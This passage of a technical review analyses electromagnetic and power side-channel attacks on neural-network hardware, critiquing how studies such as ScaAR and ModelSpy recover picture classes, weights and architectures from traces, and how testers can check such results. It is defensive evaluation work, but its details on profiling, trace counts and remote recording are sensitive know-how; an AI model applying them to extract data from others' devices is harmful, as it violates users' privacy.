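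The traces used to decide when to stop training should not also be used to measure the final result. Gammell and Roy set aside 20 percent of their profiling traces for validation and used the attack set only once, at the end. In one of their experiments, Lu and colleagues chose the network with the lowest loss on 1,000 validation traces and then attacked those same traces, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

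Class imbalance makes a network look better than it is. In the experiment by Cagli and colleagues, the network's accuracy was 27.0 percent, well above the one in nine expected from guessing evenly among the nine Hamming weights. But the most common Hamming weight occurs in 27.3 percent of random bytes, and the network almost always predicted that value or the one next to it. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network predicts each class for each true class, shows this. If a diagnosis applies to 10 percent of patients, always answering "healthy" is right 90 percent of the time, and the loss to beat is 0.325 nats rather than the 0.693 for two equally common classes. A tester who chooses the profiling pictures can use the same number from each class. When the labels are the victim network's outputs, that network determines the class sizes, so the tester may need to discard some traces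 or give the rarer classes more weight in the loss.

Sometimes the loss stays at its starting level, about 2.303 for ten equally common classes. The recording may contain no usable leakage, but a script may also have attached the labels to the wrong traces, the learning rate may be too high, or the amplitudes may be poorly scaled. Training on only 20 traces is a quick check, because a working program should soon memorise them. If the loss still does not fall, the fault is in the program or its settings. The tester can then add a small artificial pulse to every trace of one class and see how large it must be before the network detects it.

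If the training loss falls while the validation loss stays at chance, the program works but the network has learned nothing that generalises. The device may still be vulnerable. In tests by Lu and colleagues, some networks failed on raw ASCAD traces from which another design recovered the key.

### Deep learning without profiling

An attacker can also use deep learning without labelled profiling traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Wu, Perin and Picek, describes the original method, which Timon published in 2019. The attacker records traces of many encryptions with one fixed key and, for each guess at a key byte, calculates what the labels would be if the guess were right. He trains a separate network on each of the 256 sets of labels and keeps the guess whose network reaches the lowest loss. Labels from wrong guesses have little to do with the traces, so the networks trained on them learn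 more slowly.

The attacker uses a label that merges several values of an intermediate byte, such as its Hamming weight or a single bit, because a wrong guess then puts traces that do not belong together in the same class. If the label were the byte's full value, a wrong guess would often only rename the classes, and the network would learn the renamed classes just as easily. Merging values brings back part of the leakage model that profiled deep learning avoids.

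Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* applies the approach to an unprotected implementation of a newer cipher. Recovering the weights of a neural network this way would take a great deal of computation. Horvath and colleagues tried 35,330 candidates for each 16-bit weight on the Jetson Nano, so an attacker using the same candidates would have to train 35,330 networks to recover one weight.

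The method does not work for attributes, because they change from photo to photo. An attacker with 100 traces and ten classes would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰ possible sets of labels. Attribute attacks on single inferences therefore depend on profiling.

### The three methods compared

The methods overlap. A correlation attack fails when its leakage model does not match the device. In *Neural Leakage Model*, Yap, Bhasin and Zhang (2025) therefore train a network to learn that model from profiling traces. They then convert the network into a readable polynomial and use it in an otherwise ordinary correlation attack.

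The table compares the usual form of each method. The trace counts come from the experiments described above and differ greatly between devices.

| | Correlation attack | Template attack | DLSCA on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge | Known inputs, the architecture and the order of operations | A similar device with known labels, and a way to shorten the traces | A similar device and the possible classes |
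| Label | None; the attacker predicts the leakage for each guess | Usually an exact intermediate value | An attribute, such as "dog" |
| Output | The best guess for an exact value | A score for each class | A probability for each class |
| Number of traces | About 10,000 to 20 million to recover a weight on a GPU | 5,000 to 1.9 million for profiling, then 1 to about 11 | About 9,000 to 12,000 for profiling, then 1, in the ScaAR experiments of Liu and colleagues |
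| Typical failure | The leakage model does not fit, or the traces are misaligned | Too few traces for the number of samples, or classes that differ in ways a normal distribution cannot describe | The network memorises its training traces or learns a difference created by the recording procedure |

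## Judging the results on image classifiers

The usual measure of an attack network is its accuracy, the share of held-out traces it classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues report it for five kinds of victim network: a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with five fully connected layers, two small convolutional networks (CNN3 and LeNet5), and two deeper ones (SqueezeNet and ResNet18). All figures below are percentages.

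| Board | Victim network | Pictures | Victim's own accuracy | Attack on input label | Attack on output label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCU104 | MLP | MNIST | 84.2 | 45.6 | 44.9 |
| ZCU104 | MLP | CIFAR-10 | 54.3 | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| ZCU104 | CNN3 | MNIST | 98.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| ZCU104 | LeNet5 | MNIST | 86.4 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | MNIST | 90.8 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| ZCU104 | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 89.4 | 92.7 |
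| ZCU104 | SqueezeNet | ImageNet-10 | 58.1 | 64.5 | – |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4 | 96.3 | – |

A victim network's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much it leaks. On MNIST, the MLP and LeNet5 classify digits about equally well, but the attack is right 45.6 percent of the time on one and 74.5 percent on the other. Among the networks on the FPGA board, ResNet18 leaks most on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also performs far more operations per image, which gives the attack network more moments to use, but the victims differ in too many ways for these experiments to establish the cause.

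In four of the eight rows, the attack identifies the picture's class more often than the victim network does, even though the attacker has only a recording and the victim has the picture itself. This can happen because a weak victim's answer leaves out information about the picture that its early layers have already processed. Some of these victims are weak. The MLP here classifies 84.2 percent of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 98.03 percent for the MLP trained in *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026).

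The SqueezeNet row may not be a fair comparison. Liu and colleagues list victim accuracies of 58.1 percent for SqueezeNet and 69.8 percent for ResNet18 on ImageNet-10, but these match the figures PyTorch gives for its pretrained models on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, trained their own ResNet-18 and got a similar 67.82 percent on the full ImageNet. If the victim accuracies are for 1,000 classes, the victim's task was much harder than that of the attack network, which only had to choose among ten.

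### Chance level and sampling error

With ten equally common classes, guessing is right 10 percent of the time. Output labels need a different baseline because a victim network may give some answers more often than others. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) gives a suitable one. Its attack recovers the predicted class from a microcontroller's power traces with 62.2 percent accuracy, compared with 11.1 percent for always naming the most common class. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, is 62.0 percent against a baseline of 10 percent. Liu and colleagues give no such baseline for their output labels. It would matter most for the MLP on CIFAR-10, the least accurate victim.

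A measured accuracy also depends on which traces happened to be in the test set. Its standard error is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of test traces. At 40 percent accuracy and 1,000 traces, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is about twice that, or 3 points either way. The margin shrinks as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent, to 1.2 points at 96.3 percent and 1.9 points at 10 percent. A network that has learned nothing would be expected to score 10 percent, and will rarely score above 13 percent.

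Comparing two attack networks takes more care. In their 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues measured 40.07 percent accuracy on raw traces and 43.80 percent on aligned ones, a gain of about 37 traces in 1,000. If both networks were tested on the same pictures, the comparison depends only on the traces that one network got right and the other got wrong. If there were 300 of these, the standard error of the difference would be √300 / 1,000, or 1.7 points, and the gain would be just over two standard errors. With 100, the gain would be nearly four standard errors. A table of accuracies doesn't show how many such traces there were, so it helps if researchers publish the prediction for every trace.

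None of this accounts for variation between training runs or recording sessions. Liu and colleagues report 80.0 percent for CNN3 on MNIST in their main results, but a later experiment starts from an attack network that scores 84.4 percent on the same victim and dataset. (They also report 80.0 percent after remounting the equipment, so the main results may come from that test.) Such variation could easily explain a difference of three or four points between two rows of the table.

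### Reading the picture or reading the answer

Liu and colleagues conclude that traces leak more about the output than about the input, because the attack on output labels scored higher in several cases. It scored higher in three of six cases, by 0.9, 3.3 and 3.5 points.

The largest of these gains, 3.5 points, is the least convincing. CNN3 classifies 98.8 percent of digits correctly, so its input and output labels differ on only about 1.2 percent of traces, which can account for at most 1.2 points of the gain. The rest must come from traces where the two labels match. The correct answer for both attack networks is the same on those traces, so the remaining gain probably reflects differences in training or recording.

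The result for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fits the conclusion better. Suppose the attack network gets the input class only by recovering the victim's predicted class. It recovers that prediction 92.7 percent of the time, and the prediction is correct 94.1 percent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the attack should get about 0.927 × 0.941, or 87 percent, of input labels right. The measured figure is 89.4 percent, with a margin of 1.9 points. The errors probably coincide on difficult images, which would raise the expected figure a little, so recovering the prediction could explain the whole result.

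The same calculation fails badly for the MLP on CIFAR-10. The MLP classifies 54.3 percent of images correctly, and the attack recovers its prediction 41.0 percent of the time. If the attack inferred input labels only from the recovered predictions, it would get about 25 percent right, including the few cases where two mistakes cancel out. It scored 54.7 percent. The traces evidently reveal more about what the picture shows than about the class the MLP predicts. One plausible reason is that the first layer processes 3,072 pixel values, whereas the last layer computes only ten outputs and takes up much less of the trace. The MLP's mistakes may also follow no simple pattern that an attack network could learn from 9,000 examples.

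So whether the true class or the victim's predicted class leaks more depends on the victim. A tester can check this by taking only the traces from inputs the victim misclassified and counting how often the attack network predicts each of the two.

### How accuracy grows with the number of traces

When Liu and colleagues attacked LeNet5 on MNIST, increasing the number of profiling traces from 5,000 to the full set of about 9,000 cut the error rate from 30 to 25.5 percent. If the error kept falling at that rate, halving it from 25.5 percent would take about 12 times as many traces, or roughly 110,000. The team's recordings took 0.7 to 11 seconds per trace, so profiling would take between one day and two weeks. This projection is crude because the 4.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 4 points, and two measurements are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The MNIST test set also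 has only 10,000 digits, so the attacker would have to use images on which the victim network was trained, and the network may process those differently from new ones.

The start of the curve matters more than its end to someone assessing a device. An attacker with half the traces loses only a few points, so limiting their time with a similar device gives little protection.

### The 96.3 percent result

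The attack was most accurate in what looks like one of the harder settings. LeNet5 ran on a Raspberry Pi 3 under an ordinary operating system, and the team did not align the traces. The attack network identified the class of a CIFAR-10 picture 96.3 percent of the time, while LeNet5 itself is right 72.4 percent of the time.

The attack cannot have achieved this result by reading LeNet5's answer, because reading it perfectly would score about 72 percent. That figure might be the accuracy of another version of the network, since Liu and colleagues trained their FPGA networks in PyTorch and their Raspberry Pi networks in Keras but list one accuracy for both. For this explanation to work, though, the Raspberry Pi version would have to be about 96 percent accurate, and LeNet5 is a small design from 1998. Liu and Han reached 95.42 percent with ResNet-18, a far larger network, trained on all 50,000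 CIFAR-10 training pictures.

The attack network must therefore have used information about the picture that isn't in LeNet5's answer. The traces contain this information because the chip processes every pixel. But the attack network also has to learn, from only about 9,000 labelled examples, what dogs, trucks and the other classes look like in a trace. Published results show how accurate ordinary classifiers are with that many examples when they are given the pictures themselves.

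The closest match is in *Provable Data Subset Selection For Efficient Neural Network Training* (2023), where a ResNet18 trained on 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures classified 86.98 percent of test pictures correctly. It reached 80.8 percent with 5,000 pictures and 87.6 percent with 15,000. Liu and Han got only 72.8 percent with 5,000 pictures, so the details of training matter.

With 4,000 training pictures, a plain convolutional network in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) reached 76.7 percent accuracy without data augmentation, and one in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2016) reached 86.4 percent with it. With 9,000 pictures, it is reasonable to expect between 80 and 90 percent, and a careful modern training recipe might do somewhat better.

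The attack network made 3.7 mistakes per 100 classifications, compared with 13 for a classifier that is 87 percent accurate. Its input was a noisy one-dimensional signal in which neighbouring pixels may be far apart, yet it performed about as well as Liu and Han's ResNet-18, which used the actual pictures and more than five times as many of them.

There are several possible explanations, and what Liu and colleagues report does not decide between them.

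The result may be genuine. LeNet5 learned its filters from CIFAR-10's training images, so its emissions may carry features that already separate the classes. The attack network would then have less to learn from its own 9,000 examples, which should help to some extent. I find it harder to believe that this closes the whole gap, because LeNet5's own last layer uses the same features and gets 72.4 percent.

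The recording procedure may have added information about the class to the traces, through drift or the way pictures were loaded. This can happen more easily on a computer with an operating system than on an FPGA, because reading files and managing memory take a variable amount of time.

The same picture, or a near-copy, may appear in both the training and the test traces. CIFAR-10 contains near-copies, but *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) describes a version of the test set without duplicates as only slightly harder, so copies in the original collection are unlikely to explain ten points. Recording each picture several times and then splitting the traces at random could explain them.

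Using the test traces to choose when to stop training would also raise the score, but not by much. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Han found that the highest test accuracy during training exceeded the final accuracy by an average of 0.10 points. The effect would be larger with a tenth as many test examples, but still small compared with the gap.

Two more measurements would distinguish between the main explanations. The first is to train an ordinary image classifier on the same pictures used to record the profiling traces and test it on those used to record the attack traces. The second is to repeat the recording with the program loading each picture as before but, just before inference, replacing its pixel values with those of another picture, chosen at random from the same collection and already in memory. The tester then trains one attack network on the labels of the original pictures and another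 on the labels of the pictures that the victim network processed.

| Explanation | Image classifier on the same pictures | Attack on the label of the processed picture | Attack on the label of the original picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference reveals the picture in unusual detail | About 80 to 90% | High | Chance |
| Recording order or file loading reveals the class | About 80 to 90% | Chance | High |
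| Copies of a picture are in both sets | Unusually high | High, until the tester keeps all copies in one set | Chance |

Until someone does this, the 96.3 percent is weak evidence about how much a Raspberry Pi leaks. It is the study's only Raspberry Pi figure for image classes, so the claim that the attack carries over from an FPGA to an ordinary processor depends on it. The FPGA results do not. The 89.4 percent for ResNet18 is also high for 9,000 examples, but there the attack network could read off the answer of an accurate victim, which is easier than learning to recognise the picture.

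### TVLA: testing each sample for a difference

Accuracy shows that a trace contains information about the class, but not where. Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) looks for the place by comparing two groups of traces at each time sample with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average amplitudes of the two groups at that sample, s₁² and s₂² are their variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces. The numerator is the observed difference, and the denominator is the size of difference that chance would typically produce. In the smart-card readings of Kocher and his co-authors, the averages were 116.9 and 121.9 and the standard deviation was about 10. With about 2,000 readings in each group, *t* is about 16 in absolute value.

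By convention, testers report leakage where *t* is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Mikulec and colleagues note that a sample with no leakage crosses this threshold with a probability of about 6.8 in a million. This threshold is very strict for one sample but not for a long trace. Across a million independent samples with no leakage, about seven would cross it by chance, and the probability that at least one does is 99.9 percent. A threshold of about 5.7 would lower that probability to 1 percent. Real samples are not independent, so chance crossings tend to come in small clusters, which can look like real leakage. The simplest safeguard is to record a second set of traces and check whether the same samples cross again.

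TVLA usually compares one fixed input with random inputs. Liu and colleagues instead compared class 0 with the other classes, and *t* exceeded 4.5 near the first convolution for LeNet5 on CIFAR-10. In 2026, they repeated the comparison on two heavily compressed networks that use different numbers of bits for activations. One took longer to run, but both leaked similarly.

This kind of comparison covers a single class. In CIFAR-10's standard numbering, class 0 is aeroplanes, and photos of aeroplanes often have a large area of plain sky. The test may have picked up the brightness of the background rather than the aeroplane itself. That would still be a leak, because an attacker could use it to guess "aeroplane", but the result does not show that the traces also distinguish a cat from a dog.

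A large *t* also doesn't mean that an attacker can classify a single trace, because *t* grows with the square root of the number of traces even when the difference between the groups stays the same. If a tester compares 1,000 traces of one class with 9,000 of the others, and both groups have the same spread, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations is enough for *t* to reach 4.5. An attacker who used that sample alone to choose between two equally common groups would be right about 53 percent of the time. An attack network does better by combining many such samples.

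TVLA can also miss leakage, because it compares only averages. Mikulec and colleagues showed this on a microcontroller that computes one neuron of an MLP and shuffles the order of its 784 multiplications on every run. They recorded two groups of 25,000 traces that differed in a single input value, alternating between the groups so that drift would affect both equally. In one comparison, *t* stayed below 4.5 at all 108,300 samples.

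They then applied the Anderson-Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of amplitudes. It pools the *n* readings from each group, sorts all 2n of them, and checks how evenly the groups mix. Their formula simplifies to:

A² = Σᵢ (2Mᵢ − i)² / ( i(2n − i) ), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

Mᵢ is the number of readings from the first group among the *i* smallest. If the groups have the same distribution, about half of the *i* smallest readings come from each group, so 2Mᵢ is close to *i* and A² averages 1. A threshold of 11.18 for A² is as strict as the threshold of 4.5. In the constructed example from the discussion of templates, two classes have the same mean and variance but different clusters, and this test would detect the difference.

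In the comparison where TVLA found nothing, A² crossed its threshold at three samples. That alone is modest evidence, because 108,300 independent samples would produce about 0.7 crossings by chance on average, and three or more about 4 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from a correlation attack on the two most prominent A² peaks, which recovered the byte that sets the weight's order of magnitude. The same attack on the TVLA peaks did worse.

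Mikulec and colleagues also mention a method by Moos and others that trains a neural network to tell the two groups apart. An attack network's test accuracy can serve the same purpose, and it avoids the problem of a million separate tests because it is a single test. With ten equal classes and 1,000 test traces, an accuracy of about 15 percent would be roughly as unlikely under guessing as a single sample crossing 4.5. Every attack in the table above is far beyond that.

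### Grad-CAM: where the attack network looked

Grad-CAM starts from a trained attack network and one trace, and it produces a map of the regions that drove the prediction. It uses the outputs Fₖ(t) of the filters in a convolution layer, normally the last one, and the score *z* of the predicted class:

map(t) = ReLU( Σₖ aₖFₖ(t) ), where aₖ is the average of ∂z/∂Fₖ(t) over all t

The weight aₖ is large if a stronger response from filter *k* would raise the class score. The map therefore has high values where filters that favour the class respond strongly, and ReLU removes the regions that would lower the score.

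For a correctly classified MNIST trace from CNN3, Liu and colleagues' map was highest during the first convolution. They take its agreement with TVLA as confirmation. The agreement provides some support, because TVLA uses only averages while the map depends on what the attack network learned, but they did not apply both methods to the same victim network.

The map is also coarse. Each position in the last convolution layer summarises all the samples that earlier layers have pooled together, so Grad-CAM can pick out a layer of the victim network but not a single multiplication. The map also shows only the evidence the attack network used, and the trace may contain more. If leakage from the victim's first convolution is enough to identify the class, training does little to make the attack network use a weaker leak near the output. If a tester protects only the highlighted region, a newly trained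 attack network may still succeed using the rest of the trace.

Removing parts of the trace is a more direct test. The tester replaces the first-convolution segment of every test trace with the average trace for that period and measures how far accuracy falls. The tester then trains one new attack network on that segment alone and another on everything after it. Together, these accuracies would show how much information each part contains across the whole test set, rather than in a single trace.

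Liu and colleagues also present a t-SNE plot, which arranges 500 traces on a plane so that traces with similar features in the attack network lie close together. For ResNet18 on MNIST, the ten digits form clearly separate groups, but this adds little to the accuracy of 92.8 percent. Training pushes the features of different classes apart, so a network that had only memorised its training traces would separate them just as clearly. The plot is informative only if it shows held-out traces, and the team does not say whether it does.

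### The untrained victim network

Liu and colleagues used an untrained CNN3 as a control to rule out that the leak came from transferring the image across the chip. This transfer is the same whatever the weights are, but ScaAR could not predict the digit when the weights were random.

That rules out the transfer, provided both recordings covered it in the same way. The result is puzzling because random filters also process the picture, so the first convolution should still leak. This is especially true of MNIST, where most pixels are black and multiplying by zero causes little switching. A 1 has far fewer non-zero pixels than an 8, so it should cause less switching whatever the weights.

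Filters do not need training to preserve information about an image's class, either. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018) describes networks whose first stage uses fixed filters, designed mathematically rather than learned. With a trained classifier on top, they reached 87.6 percent accuracy on ten classes of larger colour photos after training on 5,000 labelled pictures. Random filters are cruder than designed ones, but an attack network trained on 9,000 traces of digits should still recover some class information from them.

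One explanation is that trained filters amplify the differences between classes. Training adjusts a network so that the values it computes vary with whatever distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and those variations may stand out from the noise. With random filters, the information would still be in the trace but too faint to detect with 9,000 examples. If so, the control shows that training makes the leak larger, and an attacker who collects more examples might still succeed against the untrained network.

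The failure could also be a side effect of how the team prepared the network. The FPGA software converts weights and activations to low-precision integers and sets the scale from their values. Small random weights could leave most activations at or near zero, so the chip would perform nearly the same computation for every picture. Liu and colleagues trigger their FPGA recordings on the strength of the emission, so a weaker signal could also make the traces start at less regular times. They also refer to "random CNN3 implementations" in the plural, which could mean that the weights changed between profiling and attack. If so, the attack network would have learned a relationship that no longer held, and it would fail even if both versions leaked.

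Liu and colleagues give no accuracy for the control, so it is hard to choose among these explanations. With 1,000 test traces, an accuracy of 11 percent would be indistinguishable from guessing, but 20 percent would be clear evidence that the untrained network leaks too. The control also covers only one victim network on one dataset and does not apply to the Raspberry Pi, where pictures reach the processor by a different route.

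A better control would shuffle the victim network's trained weights within each layer, which removes what the network has learned but keeps everything else. The filters would no longer respond to anything in particular. Because the weight values are the same, converting them to integers would have much the same effect as before, and the first layer should emit a signal of similar strength. If the attack still fails, the leak comes from the learned features. If it succeeds, the leak comes from multiplying pixels by almost any weights, and retraining the victim network would not remove it.

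## Using the trained network on another session, device or implementation

Liu and colleagues call ScaAR "implementation-agnostic", meaning that the attacker needs no detailed knowledge of the victim's hardware or software. The claim could mean that the same procedure works on many devices if the attacker trains a new attack network for each, or that one trained attack network works on many devices.

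The results support the claim about the procedure, since the same steps succeeded on two very different boards and with five kinds of victim network. But in the main experiments, the team always trained the attack network on traces from the same board and victim network that they then attacked.

The distinction matters a great deal in the phone scenario, because the attacker cannot label traces from a stranger's locked phone and has to train on another phone, hoping that the network will still work. Testers can record and label as many traces of their own device as they like, so it matters little to them. An attacker who once had physical access to the victim's device, such as a repairer, also avoids the problem. Liu and colleagues allow for this case too, and their accuracies apply best to it.

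### The same board after remounting the probe

In the mildest test, only the recording session changes, while the board and the victim network stay the same. Liu and colleagues trained an attack network on MNIST traces from CNN3 on the FPGA board, where it reached 84.4 percent accuracy. They then remounted the measurement setup, recorded new traces, and applied the attack network without retraining it. Its accuracy fell to 80.0 percent.

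If each figure comes from 1,000 traces, the fall of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. Even at the upper end, the attack kept most of its accuracy, so the network had not learned only the conditions of one session. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the new session used digits that the attack network had already trained on, which would make the test easier.

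They also do not say how closely the probe returned to its old position. Experiments on ciphers suggest this matters. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2020) trained a network on traces from one spot above a microcontroller and tested it on a grid of 100 spots across the chip. Accuracy was highest near the original spot and dropped sharply further away, even though the probe's loop was 10 millimetres wide. They suggest training on several positions. *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026) is about this problem. A tester can measure the effect by deliberately moving the probe a few millimetres between sessions.

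### The same victim network in a different circuit

In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues built one trained CIFAR-10 classifier as four different circuits on the same model of FPGA board. An FPGA can store numbers in look-up tables, the small memories that make up its general-purpose logic, or in dedicated memory blocks. It can do arithmetic in look-up tables or in dedicated multiplier circuits. The four circuits cover every combination of these storage and arithmetic options.

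An attack network trained and tested on one design identified the picture's class in 34.6 to 39.6 percent of cases. On another design, its accuracy usually fell to about 10 percent, the same as guessing. The exceptions were transfers between the two designs that do arithmetic in look-up tables and differ only in storage, where accuracy was 15.3 percent in one direction and 15.0 percent in the other. With 1,000 test traces, that is too high to be chance, but only about a fifth of the original advantage over guessing remained.

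The attack most likely fails to transfer between some designs because its network learns the electromagnetic emissions of one particular kind of multiplier. Timing does not seem to be the main obstacle. There was some transfer between two designs that take about 0.65 and 0.73 milliseconds per picture, a difference of about 11 percent, but none between two designs that differ in duration by less than half a percent and share a storage type but multiply in different circuits. The probe's position cannot explain all the failures either, because the team's photograph indicates the same position for three of the designs.

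Liu and colleagues warn that the emissions can change substantially when the same neural network is placed differently on the chip. Accuracy measured on one build of a product may therefore not hold after an update that rebuilds the circuit.

An attacker could profile many builds and train an attack network for each. Before attacking, he would have to identify the victim's build, but that may be easy, since a classifier told these four designs apart without error. He could also train a single attack network on traces from all four designs, but the study does not report testing this.

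### A second copy of the same device

Two chips of the same model emit slightly different signals when running the same computation, because their transistors and the surrounding board components vary slightly in manufacture. A network trained on traces from one chip may rely on features that are missing from another chip's traces.

Neither study by Liu and colleagues reports a test on a second copy of the device. The threat models of other recent attacks also include two devices. Alhalawani and colleagues describe a reference device for profiling and a separate victim device, but they split a single collection of recordings into training and test sets for their main dataset. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* assumes that the attacker owns a device with the same hardware as the target.

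Power2Picture reports a second-board test of neural network inference using power traces, in which recognisable digits were recovered from one FPGA board after profiling another. The traces came from sensors inside the chip, and the attack may be harder with a probe outside it. On a single microcontroller, Danial and colleagues found similar signal-to-noise ratios for power and electromagnetic traces. When they pooled traces from seven microcontrollers, the ratio was 19.6 decibels for power but only 3.1 decibels for electromagnetic traces (about 91 and 2 on a linear scale). The emissions evidently varied much more from one microcontroller to another than the power consumption did.

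To keep the network from depending on the peculiarities of one device, they trained a single network on AES encryptions recorded from ten 8-bit microcontrollers, then attacked ten others. With traces averaged over 20 recordings and compressed by linear discriminant analysis, the network identified a key byte 91.5 percent of the time. The rate varied from 81.2 percent on the worst test device to 96.4 percent on the best, so testing on only one extra device could understate or overstate the network's accuracy.

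The choice of training devices also matters. When the team trained on six devices picked at random, accuracy averaged 60 percent, but some sets of six gave 75 percent and others 30 percent or less. They got better results by choosing devices that differed as much as possible:

1. Take a few traces from every available device and calculate its average amplitude at two points of interest.
2. Start with any one device.
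3. Add the device whose pair of averages lies furthest from the mean of those already chosen, and repeat.

This reached a given accuracy with 20 to 40 percent fewer devices than random selection.

These results do not apply directly to ScaAR. An attacker cannot average 20 recordings of a photo that the victim's phone processes once. Without compression, the network of Danial and colleagues scored 0.37 percent, no better than guessing among 256 values. That failure is weak evidence about transfer, because the network did almost as badly on uncompressed traces from a device it had trained on. It had no convolutional layers, and other designs have since learned from raw cipher traces.

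Newer work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a paper on recovering sound from a phone camera's metadata, cites evidence that testing on the profiling device can overstate accuracy by a factor of ten. As remedies, it lists training on several devices, learning features that do not vary between devices, and fine-tuning the network on data from the target. *s-MDM* (2026) points out that buying and profiling many boards is expensive, and that most alternatives need unlabelled traces from the victim's device during profiling. It proposes using traces from the boards the attacker already has to generate artificial variation between devices.

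Profiling on several boards may add little work to an attribute attack. A tester with ten boards could record 900 different pictures on each, which keeps the total at the 9,000 profiling traces that Liu and colleagues typically used. The test set should consist of new pictures recorded on an eleventh board.

### What laboratory conditions leave out

Liu and colleagues slowed the processors to suit their equipment. They ran the Raspberry Pi 3 at 600 MHz instead of its standard maximum of 1.2 GHz, and the Raspberry Pi 5 at 300 MHz instead of 2.4 GHz. Their oscilloscope then took about eight samples per clock cycle on the Raspberry Pi 5, compared with one at full speed. They report that the oscilloscope's memory was still too small to hold a complete trace.

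A slow clock makes recording easier, but an attack may not need one. Alhalawani and colleagues ran their Raspberry Pi 5 at 1.5 GHz and kept about one sample for every three clock cycles, and their attack on a language model still worked. However, they fixed the clock speed to keep the computation's duration stable. A phone changes its clock speed with load and temperature, which would stretch or compress parts of a trace. ScaAR's time-shift tests did not cover this kind of distortion.

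Starting the recording is also easier in the laboratory. Alhalawani and colleagues used a trigger signal from the device to cut out the relevant part of each trace, but they do not assume that a real attacker would have this signal.

The victim devices also ran only one inference at a time. Liu and colleagues expect that an attack would remain feasible with several running in parallel, but would take significantly more effort. A phone that labels photos in the background may also be playing music or using its radio. Some of this activity would act as noise, and training on more profiling traces could make the attack network less sensitive to it. If the phone processed two photos at once, their signals would overlap, and the attack network would also have to separate them.

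Distance may be the largest difference between the laboratory setup and the hidden antenna. The magnetic field of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance at close range. Moving a probe from 2 to 20 millimetres away would weaken such a signal about a thousandfold, but would not reduce the noise from the amplifier and the surroundings. Liu and colleagues do not report how ScaAR's accuracy changes with distance.

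### Reading an architecture from metres away

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, show that some information about a neural network can be recovered at that distance. Their attack, ModelSpy, recovers the architecture of a network running on a desktop GPU from signals that the GPU emits continuously, such as those from its memory clock. Each layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, which modulates the strength of these signals. The attack uses an antenna and a software-controlled radio receiver that together fit in a backpack.

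The team first trained its attack network on records of memory activity from 2,300 architectures. A program on the attacker's own GPU can collect these records automatically. The team then fine-tuned the network on electromagnetic recordings of 260 more architectures. On another 260, recorded by default from one metre away, it identified the correct layer type for 97.6 percent of the time steps in the signal. In a separate test on one GPU model, accuracy was 86.7 percent at five metres but fell to 42.3 percent at seven. A concrete wall reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

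Xiao and colleagues also trained an attack network on one GPU model and tested it on others. Accuracy averaged 91.6 percent between models of NVIDIA's 30 series, 85.5 percent between those of the 40 series, and 70.5 percent from one series to the other. (These figures follow the paper's full results table; its text swaps the first two.) Changing the software had a similar effect. A network trained only on PyTorch recordings scored 66.9 percent on TensorFlow, another software library, and 95.0 percent after training on both. For recovering architecture, a trained network can therefore transfer to new devices to a useful degree, and more varied training data helps.

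It does not follow that an attacker could read the class of a picture from the same distance. The two attacks use very different signals:

| | ModelSpy | ScaAR on image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker recovers | The layers and their settings | The class of one picture |
| Inputs processed together | 64 to 784 | 1 |
| Samples per second | 8 million, reduced to 10,000 | 2.5 billion |
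| Position of the antenna | Usually 1 metre away, effective to about 6 | Close to the circuit board |

ModelSpy relies on patterns that stay the same across input images. A convolution layer of a given size reads and writes about the same amount of memory whether the photo shows a dog or a cat, so the pattern that reveals the layer doesn't necessarily reveal the class. The attacker can also record the same architecture many times, whereas a user's photo may pass through the network only once.

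The large batches make the signal longer and stronger, but they hide individual pictures, because each picture in a batch of 64 accounts for only about a sixty-fourth of the work. Processing one picture at a time would make the recording much shorter. At 10,000 samples a second, the 0.65-millisecond inference in the FPGA study would yield six or seven samples instead of 1.6 million. Even an attacker who kept all 8 million samples a second would get only about 5,200.

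*Kraken* found that emissions that depend on exact values can also reach an antenna one metre away, but that attack combined 2 million traces to search for a single weight. A tester could find out whether attributes can be read at a distance by recording single-picture inferences with the antenna at the board, at 10 centimetres and at one metre, and training a new attack network for each distance. If accuracy fell to chance at 10 centimetres even with many more profiling traces, the hidden-antenna scenario would look much less likely for that device.

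## Labels other than image class: language-model tokens and training-set membership

In the image experiments, each trace's label was one of ten classes. The same training procedure works with any label a tester can attach to a trace, but other kinds of labels can have far more possible values and can require the tester to know much more about the victim network.

### A series of secrets in one recording

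A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once, in the prefill phase. In the decode phase, it generates one token per step and feeds that token into the next step. A recording of one answer therefore covers a series of secret tokens, each of which can affect the trace both when the model chooses it and when the next step processes it.

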